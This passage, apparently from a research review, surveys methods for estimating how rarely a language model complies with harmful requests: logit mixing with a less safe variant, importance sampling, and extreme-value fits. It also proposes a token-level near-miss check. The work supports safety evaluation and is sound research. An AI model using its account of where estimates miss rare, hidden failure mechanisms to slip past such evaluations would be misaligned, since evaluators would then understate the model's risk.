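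In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri estimate how often a model complies with a harmful request by extrapolating from a less safe variant of it. They mix the two models' logits at each token, with a weight $\alpha$ on the original model, so that $\alpha = 0$ gives the variant and $\alpha = 1$ gives the original. They measure the mixture's compliance rate at values of $\alpha$ where compliance is common, fit a straight line to the logarithm of that rate, and extend the line to $\alpha = 1$.

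The line is an empirical finding, and they warn that it may fail elsewhere. The mathematics does not guarantee it even for one fixed response $y$. Writing $p_0$ and $p_1$ for the variant's and the original's probabilities, the mixture gives

$$\log p_\alpha(y) = (1-\alpha)\log p_0(y) + \alpha \log p_1(y) - \sum_t \log Z_t(\alpha),$$

where $Z_t(\alpha)$ makes the token probabilities at position $t$ add up to 1. The first two terms form a straight line, but the last term bends the curve downwards, so a line fitted near the variant would overestimate the original's probability. Adding up many different responses can bend the curve the other way.

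In an invented case, the probability of one kind of harmful response falls steadily from 0.1 in the variant to $10^{-9}$ in the original, while the probability of another kind stays at $10^{-6}$ throughout. Near the variant, the evaluator sees only the first kind, so the fitted line gives $10^{-9}$ for the original, where the true probability of a harmful response is about $10^{-6}$. The same difficulty arises when ordinary samples miss a hidden mechanism.

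Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B with requests that had produced no compliance in 100 responses. They used AUROC to measure how well it separated requests that produced at least one compliant response in 100,000 from those that produced none. The method did as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses. AUROC depends only on how the method ranks the requests, so, like the benchmark's calibrated loss, it does not establish that the raw probabilities are accurate.

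With at most 100 responses at each point, the fit uses rates between 50% and roughly 1% and must then extrapolate across another three orders of magnitude to reach $10^{-5}$. The method also beat importance sampling, but the importance samples in that comparison came directly from the less safe variant. Angell and colleagues tune their altered model to reduce the error, so their version of importance sampling might have done better.

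### Ranges and contribution counts

The five works make different assumptions about the tail and can verify it to different depths.

| Work | What varies | Main assumption | Approximate depth checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Prompts | Straight line for the highest scores | 1 prompt in $10^5$ |
| Dorman and colleagues | Responses | Tilted samples overlap and mix well | $10^{-6}$ |
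| Angell and colleagues | Responses, then prompts | Altered model covers the harmful responses | $10^{-4}$ for responses |
| Yang and colleagues | Responses | Altered model covers the event | $10^{-9}$ |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Responses | Log compliance rate is linear along the path | $10^{-5}$ |

None of these methods computes an effective contribution count or places its events in the central, moderate or large-deviation range. The number of prompts in an extreme-value forecast is not a substitute for this count, because the forecast concerns the largest of many scores. Neither is the number of tokens in a response, because the tokens depend on one another.

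One result from Jones and colleagues bears on this question indirectly, but it is too mixed to show that more contributions helped. A sum of more contributions should be closer to Gaussian. When they combined a model's answers to ten questions into one measure, instead of using a single question, the Gaussian's average absolute error in the highest value fell from 0.12 to 0.06. But the error in the logarithm rose slightly, from 0.12 to 0.14, and the measures included the minimum of the ten answers as well as averages.

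Some of the earlier checks still work with whole responses. An evaluator can test any extrapolation on more common behaviours and, if a graded score is available, can also draw a tilt curve and use skewness and kurtosis. Skewness and kurtosis aren't useful for a yes-or-no label because they then depend only on the probability being estimated.

The near-miss check needs a new form for whole responses. Given one harmful response, the evaluator could keep its first few tokens, sample many new endings, and record the share that are harmful, then repeat this with more tokens kept. If the share rises gradually, many tokens contribute. If it instead jumps from $10^{-6}$ to 30% when one token is added, that token accounts for 91% of the rise in the logarithm of the share from $10^{-6}$ to 1, so the harm depends mainly on that token. With 1,000 endings at each position, the evaluator could not measure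 a share of $10^{-6}$, but would see the share drop from 30% to zero when that token was removed.
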